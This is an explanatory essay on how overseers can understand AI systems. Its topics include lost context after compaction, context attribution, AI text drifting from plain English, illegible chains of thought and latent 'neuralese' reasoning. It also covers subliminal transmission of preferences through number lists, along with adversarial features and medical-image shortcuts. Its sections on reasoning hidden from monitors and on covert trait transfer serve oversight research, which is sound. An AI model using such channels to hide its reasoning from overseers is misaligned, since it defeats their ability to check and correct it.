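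Now suppose the operator has saved the midnight exchange, including this message from the dispatch agent: "If type-6 returns, move 40 megawatts west. Don't wake the crew. Keep load off Ashby until someone has checked the insulators." Once she reads it, "No further action" seems to mean that the agent had done its part and left the inspection to the day shift, so she would send a crew before any load returned to Ashby.

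But the software compacted the agent's history at 02:40. The new summary had only this on the subject: "Agreed with dispatch: for type-6 at Ashby, move 40 megawatts west, don't wake crew." At 03:12, nothing in the agent's context window mentioned insulators. "No further action" then meant that the agent's records showed nothing left to do. The agent might put the load back by itself.

| What she has read | What "No further action" seems to mean | What she would do |
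|---|---|---|
| The line | The incident is over | Let the load return |
| The line and the midnight message | The day shift has to inspect the insulators | Send a crew |
| The line, the message and the summary | The agent no longer has the instruction to inspect | Send a crew and stop the agent from restoring the load |

Everything the agent wrote was consistent with the information it had, but the engineer would have assumed the agent still had an instruction it had lost if the midnight message were all there was to go on.

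### Tracing a line to earlier text

In this example, someone had already found the relevant message and summary. A real night's log may contain dozens of agreements. Context attribution is a way to search for the passages that influenced an output, by removing or masking parts of the context and measuring what changes. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies the version that leaves out one part at a time. The measurement uses log *p*, the logarithm of the probability that the model would write the same output:

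influence of a passage = log *p* with the full context − log *p* without the passage

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of writing "No further action" with its full context and a 3% chance without the summary's sentence about Ashby. The probability falls by a factor of 20, so the sentence's influence is the natural log of 20, or about 3.0. If removing the weather warning lowers the chance only from 60% to 58%, the warning's influence is about 0.03, so the engineer should read the summary first.

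*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removes parts of prompts to check whether models can identify which part most affects their answers. One prompt asks how many hours Kalinda and her mother will need to finish a 360-piece puzzle if Kalinda adds four pieces a minute and her mother adds two. It also tells the model to give a smaller number than the calculated one. The model gave the correct answer, one hour, all five times, apparently ignoring the instruction to go lower. When the researchers removed the requirement to answer in hours, the model usually answered 60, the number of minutes, but once it answered 30, which fits that instruction. So an instruction that seems to have no effect in the full prompt can still affect the answer when another part is removed.

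Leaving out one passage at a time can also miss information that appears twice. If the dispatch agent had repeated its message at 00:30, removing only one copy might change nothing, and both would score close to zero. Removing them together would reveal the effect, but even 20 passages can be combined in more than a million ways. Some methods therefore test a sample of combinations and use regression to estimate how much each passage contributes. One such method, ContextCite, needs the model's full output probabilities, according to *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025). The grid operator may be unable to get these probabilities if it rents the model from a developer.

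Leaving out each passage in turn also takes a lot of computation, since 10,000 passages would require 10,000 extra runs on a very long text. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* offers an algorithm that estimates each passage's influence, with a proof of its accuracy for models that have a property called stability. Its estimates were accurate on Llama-3.2-1B, which is far smaller than the models that run long agent tasks. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) instead trains a model to predict whether removing text, such as the words "Hint: B", would change the answer, and what the new answer would be. Such a prediction takes less computation than a rerun, but it gives the overseer another report to check.

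Researchers usually judge an attribution method by removing the passages it ranks highest and measuring how far the probability of the original response falls. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes this test and another that checks whether the scores predict the effects of other removals. Both are good tests of influence on the output, but neither shows whether a person could understand the output after reading those passages. As the paper's title suggests, the model's prior knowledge complicates attribution. If a manual in the context window gives the grid's standard frequency and the model learned the same figure in training, removing the manual may not change the response. The engineer would then get no passage to read, even though the manual explains the figure.

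Compaction causes the most trouble for the 03:12 line, because the midnight message was no longer in the window. Attribution can trace that line only as far as the summary. The developer could then apply attribution to the summary, using the older window, and find the message that the summary's sentence came from. This might still miss the sentence about the insulators, which had little influence on a summary that omitted it. The engineer needs that sentence because the agent's later behaviour did not depend on it. She could find it by comparing each summary with the text it replaced, if the operator kept both.

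## Reports whose wording drifts away from ordinary language

Even if the operator keeps every message and summary, the engineer has to read them in the agent's own words. Suppose it writes, "The ripple the west line swallowed left an Ashby insulator inspection backlog. Calendar it." She knows the background, so she can work out that moving load to the western line kept the ripple from causing a fault, but that someone still has to inspect the insulators at Ashby and she should schedule it. A plainer sentence would have saved her the effort and the risk of guessing wrong.

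The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* reports that people who use AI coding agents call this sort of English "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models, though other agents write it too. Yuntian Deng, a professor at the university, built a translator to make it easier to read.

### Why training does not favour clear wording

A language model first learns from human text, so its wording starts out much like ours. Developers then often train it further on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more probable. An odd phrase that happens to occur in a successful attempt also becomes more probable, whether or not it helped. No one reads the attempts as part of this process, so training doesn't penalize wording that would confuse a reader.

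According to *On DeepSeek's r1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek used nearly this method for its reasoning model R1. It rewarded correct answers and a required layout, and graded the reasoning only on whether it stayed in one language. An earlier version, R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to read.

Developers also want shorter text, because every token takes computing time and space in the context window. One way to get it is to subtract a small amount from the reward for each token:

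reward = 1 (if the answer is correct) − λ × number of tokens

If the length penalty λ is 0.03 per token, a correct sentence gets a reward of 0.70 at 10 tokens and 0.67 at 11. Adding an optional "that" to help the reader therefore lowers the reward by 0.03, with nothing to offset the loss. People also abbreviate, as the partners in the card task did, but a listener who can't follow will ask, and the speaker then has to explain. Nothing in this kind of training prompts the system to explain in the same way.

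### Difficult constructions in AI-written English

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, tested whether AI systems favour constructions that people find hard to process. They collected text from 14 models. Nine were recent Claude, GPT-5.6, GLM and Kimi models, and five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families. The collection has three parts:

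- 120 casual conversations on ten topics, with another AI model playing the user.
- 45 coding sessions, in which a model looked for bugs in real software and discussed them with a simulated owner.
- 980 essays on seven school assignments.

The researchers analysed the models' replies and essays, not their chains of thought. They counted several constructions, most of which have a longer or more familiar alternative:

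| Construction | Example | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Clause without an optional "that" | the fault the agent found | the fault that the agent found |
| Noun used as a verb | calendar it | put it in the calendar |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | the asymmetry bites | the asymmetry causes a problem |
| Three or more nouns in a row | horror movie soundtrack generator | something that generates soundtracks for horror films |

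They also measured the distance between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject, because readers have to hold the first in mind until they reach the second. They counted pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a large reference collection, and calculated how hard each word was to predict from the two before it.

A model might use unusual wording because it has something unusual to say. To test this, Clark and colleagues used a translation program to turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning roughly the same. If a construction becomes rarer after translation, the model could have said much the same thing without it. For almost all the recent models, the translated text was more predictable and had fewer unattested word pairs. Nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that" mostly became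 rarer too. Clauses *with* "that" became more common, which suggests that the models had been leaving out the optional word. The changes were smaller in the essays, where stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models.

Translation programs tend to replace rare wording with common wording, so some of this change would probably appear with human text too. The differences between models are better evidence. Text from the Llama models and the most basic Olmo model changed little. Text from the Olmo version trained to follow instructions changed more, and text from the version trained to reason changed more still, about as much as text from the recent commercial models. This is the pattern to expect if later stages of training cause the problem, though those stages differ in more than one way.

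The comparison with human writing is less clear. All nine recent models used more inanimate subjects and more rare word sequences than people did, but the researchers could make those two comparisons only for essays, using 2,934 highly rated ones by American students in grades 6 to 12. A model might use rarer word sequences than a 14-year-old because it knows more words. In conversation, most of the recent models also used longer distances between grammatically linked words, more stacked nouns and more clauses without "that" than film and television subtitles did. Scriptwriters write dialogue for audiences to follow at first hearing, so subtitles are a demanding standard.

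The trend can reverse, so newer models need not be harder to read. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons across the three settings. In eight of them, the two models' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The study doesn't establish what Anthropic changed.

None of these figures measures comprehension. Earlier experiments linked the constructions to slower reading or greater effort, but Clark and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the AI-written text and answer questions about it. A reader who sees "calendar it" every day may soon stop noticing it. The engineer would learn more by having colleagues read the agent's reports in both wordings and predict what the agent would do next.

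### What a length penalty does

Clark and colleagues could not watch companies train their large models, so they tried the proposed cause on a small one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It had to turn a structured description of an event into an English sentence. The description could always be expressed in two ways, and in most cases one was a token shorter, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". Both counted as correct. The researchers varied the length penalty λ and a second penalty, β, for drifting away from the original model's wording. In theory, the best balance between the two satisfies

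odds of the short form after training = odds before × e^(λΔ ÷ β)

where Δ is the number of tokens saved. With λ at 0.1, β at 0.04 and one token saved, the odds rise by a factor of about 12. A model that had used the short form half the time would then use it about 92% of the time. With λ at 0.01, the figure would be only 56%. If β is zero, only the length of the training limits the shift.

The model used the short forms more as the length penalty rose. Without the second penalty, any length penalty led it to leave out "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on. People, by contrast, are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which is when a reader needs it most.

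The habit spread to closely related constructions that the model had not practised, such as "sure (that)" and "so (that)". Of four unrelated constructions, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only without the second penalty. The length penalty didn't affect passives or phrases such as "in order to", and the model already nearly always wrote "all the" instead of "all of the". The experiment shows that a length penalty can make wording denser, but not that it produces a private code or even a general preference for dense English.

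*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project in the SPAR research programme, tried to get a model to compress its reasoning into unreadable text that still worked, but did not succeed. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems within a token limit. With a limit of 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped doing useful reasoning and learned to write text of exactly the right length. When they lowered the limit gradually, its answers shrank to about 180 tokens and were still generally legible, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

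### Gibberish in chains of thought

Chains of thought can be far stranger than Claudish. In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong essay, a reader quotes OpenAI's model o3 as having written "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which no knowledge of grammar would help anyone interpret.

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tried to measure how common such text is. He gave 14 models difficult science questions and had GPT-4o grade how hard their reasoning would be for a monitor to follow. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed in nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters, then returned to clear English for the final answer. The Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Illegibility also rose with the difficulty of the question, so the reasoning might be hardest to read when an overseer most needs to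 understand it.

To test whether the illegible text helped QwQ answer questions, Jose cut off the model's reasoning where it became illegible and made it answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cut also removed any sensible steps that came later, and a model that has to answer early would probably do worse even if the illegible text had contributed nothing. Jose also sampled 100 answers to each question and found almost no relation between how legible the reasoning was and whether the answer was right. If the illegible text were a superior private language, the answers that followed it should have been right more often.

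The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist then questioned whether R1 normally writes this way at all. R1 is an open model, so many companies run copies of it on their own computers, and some set it up badly. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated Jose's R1 experiment with his code but a different hosting company:

| | Jose's host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
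| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | None |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, 78% of the answers from Jose's host were wrong, compared with 48% of those from the second host. A faulty installation probably both caused the gibberish and made the model worse at the task.

Jose replied that he found this convincing and that his paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He thought the results for QwQ might depend less on the host but was not confident. He also pointed out that illegible text could help a model even if legible text would help it more. The rerun doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that R1 can do better without the gibberish.

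Some separate evidence supports Jose's last point. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that meaningless filler text raised some models' accuracy on artificial reasoning tasks by up to 13 percentage points. A model does more computation when it has more tokens to process, so text can be useful without meaning anything. But models can also learn to ignore nonsense. In the SPAR project, a small model trained with a setting that often selected improbable tokens wrote strings of unrelated characters in the middle of its sums. It still wrote the steps it needed in plain English between those strings, and the researchers concluded that it had learned to ignore the rest. An overseer can't tell from the text alone whether a strange passage is helping the model or being ignored. If she can, she should have the same question run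 on another installation before trying to decipher the passage.

### Is drift the normal result?

OpenAI ran o3 itself, so a faulty host can't explain that model's unusual wording. People discussing *The unintelligibility is ours* disagree about what o3 implies. One of them, who had helped to study o3, thinks words will usually drift from their ordinary meanings when training rewards only correct answers, unless developers act to prevent it. Nostalgebraist thinks o3 is an exception. Models from many other companies, some more capable than o3, write reasoning much closer to ordinary English.

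The first commenter replies that those companies may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable, directly or by starting from an earlier model's clean examples. If so, its clarity is weak evidence of what happens without such steps. Nostalgebraist objects that if hidden training can explain every legible model, no observation could count against the theory. The objection is fair, but the explanation could still be true, and outsiders can't check it while companies keep their training methods private. R1-Zero comes closest to a model trained without such help. It mixed languages in its reasoning, which supports the first commenter's view, though nostalgebraist considers that reasoning much more readable than o3's.

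In GPT-5.3-Codex, another OpenAI model, about 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, according to documentation quoted by a participant in the same discussion. The foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them. They are much easier to interpret than o3's "illusions" because overseers can look them up in an ordinary dictionary.

### Two other ways to score a chain of thought

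Emmons and colleagues had an AI grader use their legibility and coverage scales to score five models' reasoning on hard problems. To check the grader, they had it score reasoning they had deliberately damaged. Encoding the text or replacing its words with nonsense lowered its legibility score to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, and deleting steps lowered its coverage score.

The undamaged chains scored between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. R1 scored 99.2% for legibility, which fits nostalgebraist's results much better than Jose's. The few imperfect chains tended to be repetitive or convoluted, and R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. However, the researchers graded only chains that led to correct answers, so that a confused model's poor reasoning wouldn't count as poor legibility. An overseer investigating a blackout would need to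 read the chains that led to wrong answers.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a practical test instead of a grader's opinion. They gave a small, weak model the first few steps of a strong model's reasoning and let it try to finish the problem, then repeated this with more steps until it had the whole chain. They call the weak model's average accuracy across these attempts transfer utility. If it answers correctly 20% of the time after a quarter of the steps, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 80% after all of them, the transfer utility is 50%. A chain that skips steps would score lower, because the weak model can't fill them in.

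The test covered 84,396 chains from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest accuracy, at 81%, but ranked 11th for transfer utility. Emmons and colleagues had scored the same model at 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage. An AI grader can evidently rate a chain of thought as easy to follow even when it is of little use to a weaker reader who has to continue it.

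Roytburg and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and transfer utility, but the correlation is only −0.39. Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 tied for third in accuracy and ranked first and third in transfer utility. Longer chains also tended to be more useful, which is a problem for the engineer, who has little time. A summary or a terse chain might leave out steps she needs.

The researchers then asked weak models to judge whether a reasoning chain's answer was correct. In mathematics, the weak models raised fewer false alarms about models whose reasoning transferred well. On graduate-level science questions, this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for chain length, probably because a weak model lacks the facts to check such reasoning, however clear it is. No people took part in these tests, and a model with a billion parameters may struggle with a step that an engineer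 would find obvious, or notice a pattern that the engineer would miss.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

All of these measures need text to grade. *Reflections on Neuralese* points out that even when a model writes out its reasoning, picking a single token loses almost all the information in the last layer. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,000 activations, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 64,000 bits, though most of that capacity may go unused.

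Each layer of a language model can use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens, but the last layer's result can get back to the first layer only as a written token. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than the model has layers, some intermediate results therefore have to pass through the text, where an overseer might read them.

Latent reasoning removes this bottleneck. In Coconut, a system that researchers at Meta presented in 2024, it works like this, as Nexairi Mentis' *What Is Neuralese and Why Should You Care?* describes:

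1. The model reads the question and passes it through all its layers.
2. The software skips the choice of a token and feeds the last layer's list of numbers back into the first layer as the next input.
3. After several rounds, the model goes back to writing tokens and gives its answer.

A model that reasons in lists of numbers instead of words can represent several lines of reasoning at once, whereas choosing a word commits it to one. This method reportedly did better than written reasoning on some logic tasks.

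Recurrent depth puts the loop inside the model. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model that sends its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces each token. According to Trade The News, it has two layers before the block, four in it and two after it. If the block runs 32 times, each token passes through

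2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers

instead of eight. On a harder problem, the model can run the loop more times instead of writing more tokens. It still writes ordinary text and could still produce a chain of thought, but fewer of the intermediate steps have to appear there. Geiping and colleagues suggest that it can capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words.

In the grid case, an ordinary agent might write that the ripple matches the one at midnight, that the western line can take 60 more megawatts, and that it will therefore move 40. An agent that worked this out in activations might write only "Move 40 megawatts west." The engineer can't ask for a plainer version of the reasoning, because the agent never put it into words. Training rewarded the activations only for leading to a good answer, so nothing made them correspond to words. Researchers are developing tools, such as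 natural language autoencoders, that attempt to translate them. The action log would still record the command, and the developer could still rerun the night with a different ripple.

Ordinary models also do some reasoning without writing it down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that, without a chain of thought, models such as GPT-5.5 can answer half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. That time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. A plan that would take a person hours should still leave traces in the text such a model writes, but latent reasoning could change that.

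Outsiders can't easily tell which deployed models use these designs. *What Is a Looped Transformer?* relays a report by the technology news site The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model neither confirms nor denies this. It reports that Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't link the decline to the model's architecture.

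Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes estimating how much consecutive reasoning a model can do without putting any of it into words, a figure that developers could publish. In Geiping and colleagues' model, for example, 32 loops allow about 16 times as many consecutive layers between tokens as a single pass does. The figure would give the engineer some idea of how much of her agent's reasoning might be missing from the text, though it wouldn't help her read that reasoning.

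## When a system detects what people cannot perceive

Even if the agent had written out every step of its reasoning at 03:12, the engineer would still have been reading about a ripple she can't see or hear. Someone has to turn the sensor readings into a picture, a sound or a sentence for her, and each leaves something out.

### From 200 numbers to three

Colour vision shows how much a conversion can lose. A hyperspectral camera might measure the light from each point of a scene in 200 narrow bands of wavelength. A person with ordinary colour vision has three kinds of cone, the cells in the eye that make colour vision possible. Each kind adds up the light from all the bands, weighted by its sensitivity to them:

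cone response = (sensitivity to band 1 × light in band 1) + … + (sensitivity to band 200 × light in band 200)

The eye therefore reduces 200 numbers to three. It is always possible to adjust the light in four of the bands without changing any cone's response, because the three kinds of cone set only three conditions on the four adjustments. With all 200 bands, there are at least 200 − 3 = 197 independent ways to do this. The camera would record all of these changes, which a person could not see.

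Lights that differ physically but look the same are called metamers, and screens depend on them. A phone displays yellow by mixing red and green light, and the result can look identical to the nearly pure yellow light of a sodium street lamp. Metamers also explain why a jacket and trousers can match in the shop but not in daylight.

People miss less than the figure of 197 suggests, because neighbouring bands tend to rise and fall together. In an ordinary scene, a few combinations of bands capture most of the variation. But a rare mineral or an early crop disease may cover only a few pixels and differ from its surroundings in one narrow band, and a summary of the whole scene is then likely to omit it.

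### What the usual conversions discard

False colour assigns visible colours to bands of light people can't see. A common type of satellite image displays near-infrared light as red, red as green and green as blue. Healthy leaves reflect a lot of near-infrared, so they appear bright red and a dying field stands out. But each picture shows only three bands. If a sensor records 200, showing them all would take 67 pictures, and the viewer would have to compare them partly from memory.

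Analysts often combine bands before displaying them. A standard index of plant health is

(near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

A field that reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 10% of red light scores 0.67, and so does one that reflects 25% and 5%. The index is designed to exclude overall brightness, because a passing cloud changes a field's brightness without changing the plants. Anyone who needs to know the brightness has to use a different measurement.

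People usually display sound and other vibrations as a spectrogram, which plots the strength of each frequency over time. Software calculates it from short stretches of the signal. A 100-millisecond stretch can separate frequencies about 10 hertz apart but blurs events within it, while a 10-millisecond stretch shows timing better but can only separate frequencies about 100 hertz apart. Most spectrograms also leave out phase, which is how far each wave is through its cycle at a given moment. This omission could be serious on the power grid, where the agent detected shifts in timing between sensors. These shifts are differences in phase, so a separate spectrogram for each sensor might look normal throughout the ripple.

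Slowing a recording down keeps the whole signal. A bat's call that sweeps from 80 to 40 kilohertz in five milliseconds is too high for people to hear. Played ten times slower, it becomes an audible sweep from 8 to 4 kilohertz lasting 50 milliseconds, but an hour of recording then takes ten hours to play. Some bat detectors avoid the delay by shifting the pitch as the bat calls, though many of these cover only a narrow range of frequencies at once. No conversion would let a listener know what echoes are like for Nagel's bat, but she can learn to recognise species from the converted calls.

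The designer of a display has to decide what to keep before anyone looks at it. The engineer could plot all four hundred sensors as rows on one screen. A disturbance travelling from west to east would appear as a diagonal line if the rows were in geographical order, but it might look like noise if they were in alphabetical order.

### Self-reported race in X-rays

People can sometimes look at the same image as a model and not see what the model uses. In the best-known case, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained standard image classifiers to predict from chest X-rays whether patients had described themselves as Black, White or Asian. They treated race as a social and legal category, not a biological one. Radiologists widely believed that nobody could identify a patient's race from such images.

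The researchers used three collections containing about 680,000 chest X-rays. They tested each model on new images from its own collection, then on the other two to check whether it had learned something specific to one hospital. They measured AUC, here the chance that the model gives a higher score for "Black" to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient from another group. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The main models scored between 0.98 and 0.99 on their own collections and between about 0.96 and 0.98 on the others. Models also predicted race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck, though usually less accurately.

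Gichoya and her colleagues then tried to find the cue. They tested whether some known difference between patients could predict race without the image, and whether models still succeeded after losing part of the image:

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | Up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |
| Image with the brightest areas, such as bone, flattened | About 0.95 |
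| Image reduced to 160 × 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |

They also divided the images into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole image. There were exceptions. In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, the middle square of the bottom row gave an AUC of only 0.60. Another test used a filter that kept only fine texture. The radiologists on the team could not tell that the resulting images were X-rays, but models trained on them still predicted race well.

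Later research has explained part of this. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, counted how many pixels of each shade of grey an image contained and discarded their positions. The counts alone gave an AUC of up to 0.77, compared with 0.99 for full images. Some of the signal is therefore in the overall mix of greys, which can reflect a patient's build as well as the machine's settings. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traced part of the effect to how hospitals take the images, including the view from which they X-ray the patient.

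Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, showed how a model can seem to detect race when it is detecting something else. Their models predicted race from heart ultrasound videos much less well, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.71 at a second hospital system. When they changed the mix of patients in the training data so that race coincided more or less closely with age or sex, the AUC for race varied between 0.53 and 0.85. Age and sex can't fully explain the X-ray results, because the combined test in the table reached only 0.65, but many small cues of this sort might add up.

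Nobody has found a single sign that a radiologist could learn to look for, but developers can weaken the signal without fully understanding it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained models to diagnose disease and measured how well race could be predicted from the models' internal states. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 on images from another hospital and hardly affected diagnosis.

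Banerjee and colleagues warn that a model could use race to misdiagnose every Black patient, and a radiologist looking at the same images would not notice. A hospital can detect this by comparing the model's error rates between racial groups, but only if it has recorded patients' race.

### Useful patterns that look like noise

A model can rely on patterns in photographs that look like faint noise to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. They suspected that the alterations changed real patterns in the images, although researchers had often treated such errors as flaws in the classifier.

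They define a feature as any number that a program can calculate from an image, such as how furry it looks. With the label set to +1 for cats and −1 for everything else, a feature is useful if

average of (label × feature) > 0

It is robust if this average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging change allowed to each image. A feature that is useful but not robust helps with ordinary photographs and fails when someone tampers with them. To find out whether such features exist, the researchers did the following:

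1. They took a photograph, for example of a dog, and picked another label, such as "cat".
2. They altered the pixels very slightly until a standard classifier called it a cat. To a person, it was still plainly a dog.
3. They labelled it "cat", did the same for the whole training set, and trained a new classifier on the result.
4. They tested the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

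To a person, the training set would look mislabelled. When the new labels were chosen at random from ten categories, the classifier still got 63.3% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all the images in a category received the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned what dogs look like would have called them cats. The classifier trained on this version still scored 43.7%, so the slight alterations to the images must have contained information that a classifier can use to recognise real cats.

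Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some altered images don't use these features but exploit blind spots in one model, which it calls "adversarial bugs". People may also perceive the patterns better than the original account implies. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites experiments with images made by two methods, in which people agreed with the machine's labels well above chance.

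Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a classifier relies on a pattern that means nothing to people, no explanation of its answer can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. For example, "It has pointed ears" would be easy to understand but might have little to do with why the classifier said "cat".

### A preference passed on through numbers

The same problem can occur in text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, which they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550". They discarded replies containing anything besides three-digit numbers and separators. They then trained a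 "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining examples and asked it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its replies. After training on numbers from the teacher that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of replies in one set-up, even though a person could read all those numbers and find nothing about wolves.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same underlying model. A likely reason is that the two then have nearly the same weights, so adjustments that make the student's numbers more like the teacher's also make its other behaviour more like the teacher's. A model with different weights could train on the same lists and learn only how to continue number sequences, so the lists don't contain a code that a clever enough reader could break.

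Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They trained most of their students with LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of 4,000 × 4,000 weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The preference appeared at middling ranks, was weaker at very low and very high ones, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time without the instructions it had seen in training.

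They conclude that the effect is a by-product of LoRA. That may be too strong, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works. In either case, an overseer who wants to know what a student has picked up should question the student, since she can't find out by reading the training data. She also has to think of the right question, and she would have no reason to ask about wolves after reading the numbers.

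### Artificial touch and smell

Other systems have sensors that work quite differently from human senses. One common robot touch sensor is a soft gel pad with a camera behind it. When the pad presses against an object, the camera films how the gel deforms, and a model calculates the object's shape and the force of contact. *Digitizing Touch with an Artificial Multimodal Fingertip* (Lambeta et al., 2024) describes one that registers vibrations up to 10,000 hertz, about ten times the limit for human skin. An overseer can look at the camera's pictures, so much of what the sensor detects is easy to show her.

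Smell is harder to display. An electronic nose is a set of gas sensors that each react to many substances, so a program has to recognise ammonia, for example, from the pattern across all of them. The sensors also change with age. Vergara and colleagues (2012), in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, exposed 16 sensors to six gases over three years and found that a classifier trained on the early readings became less accurate on later ones. The word "ammonia" on the device's display can therefore become less reliable without anyone noticing, unless someone regularly tests the device with a known sample.

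*A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Olfactory Perception* (Lee, Mayhew and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that describes smells without sensing anything. People have about 400 types of smell receptor, compared with three types of cone in the eye, and molecules with similar structures can smell quite different. The researchers trained a neural network on about 5,000 molecules that perfume experts had described in words such as "fruity". The network uses a molecule's atoms and bonds to calculate the molecule's position on a 256-dimensional map, where nearby molecules tend to smell alike. It then uses that position to predict which words people would choose.

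The researchers tested the network on 400 molecules that were not in its training data. A trained panel of at least 15 people sniffed each molecule and rated how well 55 words described its smell. The researchers compared the network's predictions and each panellist's ratings with the panel's average. The network came closer to the average than the median panellist did for 53% of the molecules, so it was about as reliable as a typical trained person.

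People cannot picture the network's 256 dimensions, but they can check whether a molecule smells fruity by smelling a sample. They can do this because the network learned from human descriptions of things people can smell. Carbon monoxide has no smell, so a human panel could not check an electronic nose's report of it, and an overseer would need a second instrument.

### Checking by another route

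Suppose a model examines a scan and reports, "The tissue looks abnormal." If a radiologist said this, a colleague could ask where and look for herself. But looking won't help if the model is responding to something nobody can see, and what people can learn from the report then depends on how else they can check it.

With a biopsy, they can give it a fairly exact meaning. Imagine 10,000 areas of tissue, of which 1% are cancerous. The model flags 90 of the 100 cancers and, by mistake, 5% of the healthy areas, or 495. Of the 585 areas it flags, 90 are cancerous:

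90 ÷ 585 ≈ 15%

"Looks abnormal" then means about a 15% chance of cancer, and a surgeon can act on this without knowing what the model detected. The meaning also depends on the patients, so in a specialist clinic where 10% of areas are cancerous, the same report would mean a chance of about 67%. Doctors would find the cancers the model missed only by also checking some of the areas it had not flagged.

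A second instrument can check a model's report, as a biopsy can. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* notes that models can predict blood pressure and smoking from photographs of the retina. A doctor can check blood pressure with a cuff and smoking by asking the patient. RSNA's *AI Tool Extracts Body Composition Data from Routine Chest X-Rays* describes a model that estimates muscle and fat. CT, MRI and a low-dose X-ray method called DEXA measure these accurately but are impractical for screening everyone. A hospital could scan a few hundred patients both ways and use the results to estimate the model's likely error for the rest.

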